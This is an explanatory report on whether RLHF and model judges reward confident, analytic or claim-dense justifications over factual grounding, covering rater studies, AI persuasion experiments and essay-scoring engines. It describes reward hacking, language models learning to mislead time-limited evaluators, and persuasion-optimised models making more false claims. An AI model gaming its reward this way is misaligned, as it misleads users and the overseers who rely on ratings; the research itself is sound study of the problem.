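# Rewarding confident analysis over factual grounding in model-written justifications

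## What a justification is and how training scores it

A justification is the text that a person or language model gives to support an answer, judgment or forecast. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude constantly write them, for example to explain why one diagnosis is more likely than another, why a contract clause is risky, or why an election will probably go a certain way. The companies that build these chatbots train them partly on judgments of how good their responses look. Those judgments come from paid raters, ordinary users and other language models. If the judges favour text that sounds confident and analytical over a few dry statements that a reader could check, training will produce models that sound confident and analytical, whether or not their answers improve.

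The evidence on this is mixed, and part of the trouble is that "sounds convincing" covers several different things.

### Two justifications for one forecast

Take an invented case. Will dockworkers at the port of Ellery go on strike before 1 July? Two forecasters each put the chance at 10%, and each adds a rationale, the usual name for a justification that accompanies a probability forecast. The port, the union and every figure are fictional. The assured justification reads:

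> There will undoubtedly be no strike. The incentive structure drives both sides towards accommodation, because escalation would erode the union's leverage while exposing management to reputational costs it cannot absorb. Compromise is therefore the only stable equilibrium.

The sparse justification reads:

> The union has held 20 strike ballots since 2004, and 2 led to a strike within three months. The port authority's notice of 14 May lists talks until 15 July. I put the chance at 10%.

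The sparse version opens with a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a given way. Suppose the ballot count is right and the notice exists.

Four properties separate these texts:

- Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds. A strengthener such as "undoubtedly" raises it, and a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" lowers it.
- Analytic style is wording that signals reasoning: causal links, abstraction, technical vocabulary, a firm thesis.
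- Apparent evidence means figures, names, citations and specific claims that look like support, accurate or not.
- Grounding is the degree to which the claims are true and supported by evidence a reader could check.

The assured justification is confident and analytic in style but has no evidence of either kind. The sparse one is nearly the reverse, which makes the pair a poor experiment as it stands. If a rater picks the assured version, nobody can tell whether confident wording like "undoubtedly" or analytic vocabulary like "equilibrium" led to the choice.

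Small edits can change one of these properties while leaving another largely intact. If the assured version opens with "I'm not sure, but I doubt there will be a strike" and "the only stable equilibrium" becomes "perhaps the likeliest outcome", the confidence drops but the talk of incentives stays. Cutting that version down to "There will undoubtedly be no strike, it is out of the question" removes the analysis and keeps the certainty. In the sparse version, replacing the figures and the date with "the ballot records and the port authority's latest notice both point to no strike" reduces the apparent evidence, but grounding stays roughly the same because a reader who checks those sources finds the same support as before. The most important edit changes 20 ballots to a false 35 and cites a notice that the port authority never published, which removes the grounding while leaving the apparent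 evidence as good as it was.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made edits of this kind at scale in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite a response to amplify one feature, then rewrite it back, so that both members of a pair had been through the same process. In their example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The jargon version also names bodily mechanisms that the plain sentence lacks, so the edit adds a little apparent evidence as well as jargon.

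Real rationales tend to fall between the two invented ones. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 55,000 rationales from a forecasting tournament, in which people submit probabilities for real events and are scored against what happened. On 20 December 2013, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January. The forecaster reasoned that time was running out, that Washington still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, and that Kim had not signalled willingness. A reader could check these claims, but the forecaster supported them with no figures or sources.

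In the same study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, with separate scores for confidence, causal reasoning and factual grounding. "Extreme Confidence" covers unqualified statements that something will or will not happen. "Causal Reasoning" requires a specific driver and a clear account of its effect, and "Fact Based" requires that most of the text consist of statements with verifiable details. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. Fewer than 1% included an assessment of a source's reliability. GPT-4o worked from the text it received, however, so a high "Fact Based" score shows only that a rationale appears to contain evidence, and the version with 35 false ballots would also score high.

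### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on human judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model then writes several responses to the same prompt, and people compare them. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

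In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with two responses side by side and said which they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a single choice can be quite noisy.

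Preference data are the stored record of such choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets open to researchers typically hold the prompt, the responses and a label for the preferred one, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater's ID. It describes the label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. The reason for the choice is usually missing. One rater might pick the sparse justification because she looked up the port authority's notice, and another because it was short, but both choices would be recorded with the same label.

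The reward model reduces all this to a single number per response, and developers fit it so that the difference between two numbers predicts which response raters chose. Truth affects the fit only to the extent that it swayed the raters. During the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, but it limits good and bad changes alike. According to the textbook, commercial developers repeat this process many times, with new comparisons and new reward models.

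*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: correctness, which is what developers want; the approval of human evaluators working under time limits; and the automatic stand-in for that approval, which is what training maximises. In the paper's question-answering task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that averaged some 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than most people can read in that time. If such evaluators are susceptible to rhetoric, a stand-in fitted to their verdicts will probably favour rhetoric too, and a model can then score well by being rhetorical. This is reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what it was meant to measure.

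### Where a language model does the judging

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge instead, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Unlike a conventional reward model, which returns only a score, a model judge can also write out its reasons. The two categories now overlap, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts model judges as one kind of reward model.

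The judge's instructions are written in ordinary prose. A prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025) instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore length, explain itself briefly, and then name a winner. Accuracy is only one of the six criteria, and the prompt gives the judge no way to check it. Another prompt, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), instructs the judge to write its own answer before reading the candidates' answers, then compare them with its own. This gives the judge a reference for the comparison, but the reference comes from the judge itself rather than an outside source.

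Model judges can replace people in labeling preference data, comparing finished models for published rankings, and assigning rewards during training. Developers increasingly use rubrics to assign those rewards. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the score is calculated. Each criterion has a weight, the judge marks it met or unmet, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for the strike forecast gives 2 points for a base rate, 1 for a dated source and 1 for a clear conclusion. The assured justification earns 1 of 4 points, or 0.25. The sparse one earns 1.0, and so does the version of it with 35 false ballots.

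In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of this problem by checking the answer against a known solution. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the verifier.

### Grading without checking

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) built a judge that can run Python programs. They specify that this helps only with criteria whose truth is a computable function of the response's text, such as word counts, forbidden terms and arithmetic. The judge assesses everything else by reading and reasoning. Given only the text, a program could confirm that the sparse justification has three sentences and that 2 out of 20 is 10%, but not that the union held 20 ballots, because that fact is in the union's records.

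So a grader with no access to the records, and no prior knowledge of them, cannot tell the true version from the false one. It must base its score on visible features such as tone, vocabulary, length and the presence of figures. Psychologists call this the lens model, in which a judge who cannot observe a quality directly infers it from cues. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applied the model to 29,347 responses that people had rated in late 2023. Participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Yet length was the strongest correlate of how factual they found a response, and the density of numbers and names had almost no association with it after accounting for other features. These are correlations, and longer responses may contain more information. The study also measured numbers and names by counting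 digits and capital letters, which is a crude gauge of apparent evidence.

Cues such as numbers have some value. Someone who has looked up the ballot records is more likely to write down a number, so a preference for numbers sometimes rewards grounding. But a language model can write a number without looking anything up, and once training rewards numbers, there is no reason to expect justifications that contain them to be better.

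More knowledge partly solves this problem. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples in which a model judge working from memory confidently misgraded answers to trivia questions, such as who voiced a minor SpongeBob character, and corrected its verdicts after a search. Searching did not always help, because some results were off topic and the judge sometimes misread good ones. Liu and colleagues found that limited knowledge held judges back when they graded long research reports, notably where a report called for up-to-date information. Forecasts nearly always depend on recent facts, so a grader working from memory is poorly equipped to assess them.

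### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts do have one advantage, which is that the event eventually happens or fails to. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occur. The idea applies to words as well: if a model's "undoubtedly" statements turn out true 70% of the time, the word promises too much. (Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" for something else, a grader's disagreement with the human majority.)

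The Brier score grades a single forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The 10% forecast for Ellery scores 0.01 if there is no strike and 0.81 if there is one. If the real chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% will average 0.09 over many such cases. One who says 0%, which is what "undoubtedly" amounts to, will average 0.10, and one who says 40% will average 0.18. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This makes the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule and a candidate for use as a training reward.

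The Brier score measures only the accuracy of the probability, not the quality of the written rationale. Both Ellery forecasters said 10%, so they get the same score whatever happens at the port. Researchers need many rationales and outcomes to learn whether a way of writing is associated with good forecasting.

### Three claims to test

The worry about assured justifications breaks into three claims, each of which could turn out false:

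1. Readers prefer assurance. With grounding held fixed, people rate a justification higher when it expresses more confidence or has more analytic style.
2. Graders learn that preference and enlarge it. Reward models and model judges favour the assured version by a wider margin than people do.
3. Trained models respond. After training against such graders, models write more assured and analytic justifications, with no matching gain in grounding or calibration.

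The claims depend on one another only loosely. Models could drift towards assurance even if human raters don't prefer it, because a model judge might. The human preference may also be slight at first. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train several reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The claim about graders requires a fitted model to turn a slight preference like that into a stronger one.

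The claim about readers needs qualifying. Karvetski and colleagues analysed how tournament participants rated one another's rationales and found that length and apparent facts strongly raised the ratings. Participants barely rewarded or penalised extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of a less accurate forecast among everything the study measured. If raters of chatbot responses behave the same way, training may favour text that looks less like the assured justification than like a longer version of the sparse one, and its ballot count could still be wrong.

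## How people judge explanations by tone, length and apparent facts

To test whether readers prefer confident writing, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied how certain chatbot responses sounded and examined how this affected people's judgments of them. They also looked at whether confident wording makes people miss mistakes.

### Assertive responses and missed errors

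Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. To change the tone, the researchers added a preamble, a hidden instruction before the user's request. In one preamble, they told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. In another, they told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They used two more to vary complexity, one requiring short words suitable for a child and the other "long words and technical terms". A fifth set of responses had no preamble.

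Crowdworkers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, then judged 1,500 responses. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors such as false statements and repetition, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. A preamble can change how many mistakes a model really makes, so the crowdworkers' marks could not settle the matter alone. The three authors therefore annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the truth. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out responses that refused the request:

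| Preamble | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Without a preamble, the researchers found errors at nearly five times the rate crowdworkers did. For assertive responses the researchers' rate was eleven times as high, and for cautious ones less than twice. Crowdworkers had the order of the three tones backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most.

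The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual statements, so they had fewer chances to contain errors. This accounts for the figures in the authors' column, but not for why crowdworkers thought the cautious responses were worse than the ones with no preamble.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression of a response first and then mark errors to match. Their earlier work, in which they showed annotators some responses next to requests the model had never received, supports this. A summary shown with the wrong article, for example, is irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions asked annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these responses down for factual errors. An assertive tone could improve the overall impression and so lead annotators to mark fewer errors.

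The instructions also told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, which is a short time to check two responses for half a dozen kinds of error.

Even the errors that people noticed had a limited effect on the scores. In the earlier round, the researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's overall quality score more than any other type of error, and that a factual error lowered it far less.

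Crowdworkers found factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex responses, but missed more of them in assertive ones. Technical vocabulary, one part of analytic style, therefore did not make them noticeably more trusting of the facts. It may still have raised their opinion of the responses, because complex responses got slightly higher quality scores. Across all the responses, quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations do not establish causation, and the two features overlapped, since people also rated simply worded responses as less assertive.

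The authors' column needs to be read with some caution. If they spread their 300 examples evenly, each percentage rests on about 60 responses, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses. The gap between authors and crowdworkers is much too large to be explained by the small sample, although the authors concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023, so their error rates are of little use for judging current chatbots.

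*Trust Me on This* (2026), a more recent study of systems that look up documents before they answer, is consistent with the broader finding, though it does not repeat the experiment. It reports that many participants preferred the objectively worse of two responses to the same query when that response was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

### Longer explanations and misplaced belief

Finding errors is hard work, and most chatbot users never try. They believe an answer to some degree. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured that belief by having participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice items from academic subjects and others were trivia.

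The researchers picked questions that the models often got wrong, so accuracy ranged from 50% to 63%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a later user study, gives the reason for controlling accuracy this way. If a model is nearly always right, people who trust everything are right most of the time, so every style of explanation appears to work well.

One measure, discrimination, was how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

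In a second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations in nine versions. These began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths: a bare statement of about 9 words, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, and a long one of 64 to 115. Each increase in stated certainty or length raised participants' confidence in the answer.

The long explanations, with roughly ten times as many words as the bare statements, made readers surer of the answer but did not help them tell right from wrong. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

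It is hard to tell why the longer explanations impressed people, because they contain more reasons and apparent evidence as well as more words. The hedged versions also differed in more than tone, because a model told to sound unsure will add specific doubts. For example, one question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. The correct answer was that they share a velocity, but when GPT-3.5 was asked to express doubt about this, it suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

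Hedges helped when they reflected the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the judgments where the wording had matched that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's probability was low. In these cases, participants were better at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones, and their confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

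### When confidence backfires

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to one who was reasonably well calibrated. They also thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the experiment that tested it, had been right more often. Price and Stone called this assumption that more confident advisers are more knowledgeable and more often correct the confidence heuristic.

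Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is reasonable when people who know more also sound surer, which is often the case. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people do this only until they learn how confidence and accuracy are related in a particular person. In an earlier experiment, as The Psychologist describes it, participants read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident and found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that an error hurts a witness's credibility more when the witness was sure of it.

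This suggests that overconfidence should backfire, and it can when people find out who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. The fictional advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and were either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five.

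In the first study, 184 participants learned the real weight after each photograph. They rated advisers' credibility on a five-point scale, giving 4.00 to those who were confident and accurate, 2.84 to those who were unsure and wrong, and 2.23 to those who were confident and wrong. Confidence had no significant effect on how far participants moved towards the advice.

A second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback they received. Those who got none rated confident advisers more credible than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20). On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. Whether the adviser was right made no difference, but these participants had no way to know.

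Other participants had five chances to buy feedback, each time for one of the lottery tickets they were earning towards a $100 prize. They bought it 1.58 times on average when the adviser was unsure, but only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Those who never bought feedback were much more persuaded by confident advisers than by unsure ones, while those who did were equally persuaded by both. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because participants chose whether to buy feedback.

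People who rate chatbot responses usually aren't told afterwards whether a response was right, and checking it takes time. If assertive text discourages checking, that might be why the crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment missed errors in it. This is a guess, since the experiment compared the errors people marked and not how often they searched. If it is right, access to Google helps raters less than it seems to, because they would use it least on the responses that most need checking.

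### Doubting yourself and stating the odds

Whether hedging lowers ratings depends on the kind of hedge. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to separate the effects of an adviser's lack of confidence from those of uncertainty in the advice itself.

Participants in some of the studies predicted the results of real sports games with the help of advice based on betting markets. In one example from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said "I am not sure" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs would win a game, while others just predicted the win. Participants gave lower ratings to the advisers who said they were not sure, consistent with earlier research.

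Other advisers expressed uncertainty about the game instead of about themselves. They said that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, or were "more likely" to win, or that two teams would score between 197 and 217 points. Participants rated this advice at least as highly as flat predictions. When choosing between two advisers, most leaned toward the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was that participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

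In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around advisers' numerical estimates. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Some readers may even prefer moderate confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when a high degree of certainty was possible.

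These results narrow the claim that readers prefer assurance. People accept a stated probability, such as the "I put the chance at 10%" that ends the sparse justification for the Ellery port strike, but penalise statements like "I'm not sure, but I doubt there will be a strike". The chatbot experiments mainly tested the second kind of uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence expressed in the model's answers, and the other experiment used the cautious preamble to instruct models to act as if they did not know the topic. Neither experiment shows that a chatbot would lose favour by stating a probability plainly.

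### How the number of claims persuades

The advisers in these experiments mostly gave predictions with little supporting evidence. When a persuader can also offer facts, the facts appear to matter more than tone.

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with the model, then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

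The model followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, or deep canvassing, a technique political campaigners use in long personal conversations. The most effective prompt, which was to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

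To see why, the researchers counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify or refute. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The average correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts, the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99. The wider set of conditions, which also varied the model and its training, provides better evidence. Across those conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion.

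A second model used web searches to check whether the claims were true. It rated 81% of them accurate overall, but the share was lower under the facts-and-evidence prompt, which persuaded best. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate under that prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

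These percentages don't show that participants in the facts-and-evidence group received more true information and several times as much false information. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 otherwise. Using 25 and 10 as round figures, a participant in the first group read about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 in the second.

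The falsehoods themselves probably did not persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. It seems that a model under pressure to produce many facts produces less accurate ones, and that readers do not penalize it for them.

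### Training a model to persuade

The same experiments included a small-scale version of the process that worries people about RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the participant received the highest-scoring one. This is milder than RLHF because it doesn't change the language model itself, but both methods use a reward model's score to favor some replies over others.

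On two openly available Llama models, selecting replies with a reward model trained only on opinion change raised persuasion by 2.32 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Commercial models, which had already been through their developers' own training, gained only about 0.63 points in persuasion on average.

More persuasion did not always come with less accuracy. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

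Commercial training made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, so they could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

### Language models against champion debaters

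Human persuaders use facts too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did.

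The AI also averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and responded almost immediately. In a second study, the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. Its claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters, who had received extra coaching in the meantime.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If readers were filtering out false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better.

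The number of claims does not fully explain persuasion, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each debater's conversations, a 54% increase, to reach roughly 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The limits also changed length and speed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims.

Confident wording does not explain the AI's advantage either. The models used fewer strengtheners and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both did not reduce their lead. This counts against explanations that attribute persuasion mainly to a confident tone, at least when the alternative explanation is a high density of apparent facts.

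The advantage of facts has persisted with a newer model than those in the original experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same facts-and-evidence prompt to a newer OpenAI model and had it talk to 1,500 adults in the UK. Opinions moved by 12.6 points. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI made practically no difference. But when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more. So people can resist a stream of facts when they have a reason to be suspicious, but raters comparing two chatbot responses seldom have such a reason.

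### From changed minds to ratings

Changing someone's opinion is different from earning a high rating, so these experiments don't directly test what raters choose. But participants in the 2026 experiments did score their partner on several qualities after each conversation. When the AI's responses were limited in length and speed, its scores for strong arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as its score for enjoyment. The tournament forecasters who rated one another's rationales also rewarded length and apparent facts.

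Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters for politics but hardly affects training, because raters record their choice within minutes.

Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

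On this evidence, the sparse justification for the Ellery forecast should do better with readers than the confidence heuristic alone would predict, because it includes a ballot count and a dated notice as well as a probability stated without self-doubt. The version with 35 false ballots should do equally well, because readers reward apparent evidence and an assured tone, and it has both even though neither makes it factually grounded.

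## What essay graders and scoring engines reward

Testing companies have long had to grade huge numbers of short arguments quickly, using graders who cannot look up what the writers claim. Researchers have fitted automatic scorers to human grades since the 1960s, and critics have found ways to fool these scorers. Essay tests are therefore a useful comparison for model training, although they have a different purpose.

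### How readers scored the SAT essay

In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, the admissions test it runs for US colleges. Readers scored the essay holistically, giving one overall grade instead of separate marks for separate qualities. Two trained readers each chose a grade from 1 to 6, and the student received the sum. If the two grades differed by more than one point, an expert settled the grade.

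*Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a College Board study by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, lists what readers took into account: the writer's point of view, reasoning, focus, choice of evidence, organisation and use of language. The list does not include whether the evidence was accurate. Readers also had little time to check anything, because the College Board told them to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it, as Winerip (2005) reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*.

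The omission was deliberate. The official guide for scorers, as quoted by Winerip, said, "You are scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts." It allowed for essays that date the American Revolution to 1842 or describe *Anna Karenina* as an upbeat play by a French author called Joseph Conrad. Les Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, also quotes these examples in *New SAT*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that criticises the omission.

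College Board officials told Winerip that anxious students write badly, and that a forgotten date should not stop them. That is reasonable for a test in which students cannot consult books, but it meant that an essay could earn the top grade even if it gave the wrong year for the attack on Fort Sumter, which began the American Civil War, and said that two shots were fired instead of some 4,000. *Writes of passage*, in the magazine WORLD, describes a student whom Perelman coached for the test. The student's essay blamed economic competition with Russia for ruining the US economy and prompting the New Deal, and scored 5 out of 6.

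Perelman advised students to write as much as possible and "include lots of facts, even if they're made up". He was recommending apparent evidence without grounding.

### Length and the clock

Perelman also counted the words in 54 graded sample essays that the College Board had published. He told Winerip that anyone who graded them by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

This figure does not hold for ordinary essays. Kobrin and colleagues analysed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the test and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, so length accounted for 39% of the differences in scores. One essay of 220 words, well below the average of 290, received 11 out of 12. Perelman's samples were essays the College Board had picked to illustrate each grade, and officials admitted they should have included good short ones. The College Board had an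 interest in a lower figure, but 0.62 is in line with earlier research on other tests.

Readers may even have responded to how long an essay looked. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 out of 12, compared with 5.3 for the rest. When Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for word count, the gap narrowed to 7.2 against 6.5. At the same word count, an essay reaches the second page because of larger handwriting or wider spacing, neither of which improves the argument.

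How closely essay scores track length depends on the task. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compiles results from several tests. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had three days. The tests differed in other ways too, so time may not explain the whole decline. Still, it makes sense that length is informative when students write about an unfamiliar topic under time pressure, because those with more to say and better command of the language will usually write more. A language model can produce a thousand words almost as easily as a hundred, so the length of its answer is much less informative.

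### Replacing qualities with counts

Ellis Page, who developed the first automatic essay scorer in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities teachers care about from the measurable proxies for them. A computer of his time could not judge whether an essay's words were well chosen, for example, but it could calculate the proportion of them that were not on a list of common words.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for postgraduate applicants, used the same approach in its scoring engine, e-rater. Perelman describes the main proxies in the version he studied:

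| Quality | What e-rater measured |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Number of expected parts, such as an introduction, main points and a conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts in words |
| Vocabulary | Average word length and the rarity of the words |
| Relevance to the topic | Similarity of vocabulary to that of graded essays |
| Correctness | Errors detected in grammar, usage and spelling |

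ETS then weighted the measures so that their weighted sum matched human readers' grades as closely as possible. None of the measures requires the essay to be true or even make sense. ETS researchers later found that a word count could replace the measures of organisation and development.

A reward model is a similar kind of scorer, but it learns its proxies from data, while people chose e-rater's by hand. It could therefore pick up on meaning that e-rater misses, or on proxies that nobody thought to look for.

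### Top scores for nonsense

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, to show how poorly proxies could measure quality. It took them four weeks of weekly meetings (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*).

A user enters one to three keywords. The program builds sentences at random from a set of grammatical rules, filling them with the keywords, related terms and long, rare words. It adds stock phrases from student essays, such as "in all likelihood" and "as I have learned in my philosophy class", and arranges the sentences into paragraphs. The sentences mostly have the structure of English, but they mean nothing. From the keywords "snow" and "holidays", the program produced the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

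The essays received high scores from all four engines the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, My Access (a classroom version of the commercial engine IntelliMetric) and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. The fullest results are for e-rater, which the team used through a paid GRE practice website. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the scores of 38 essays on the GRE's six-point scale. Sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. The automatic feedback on top-scoring essays included the comment "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

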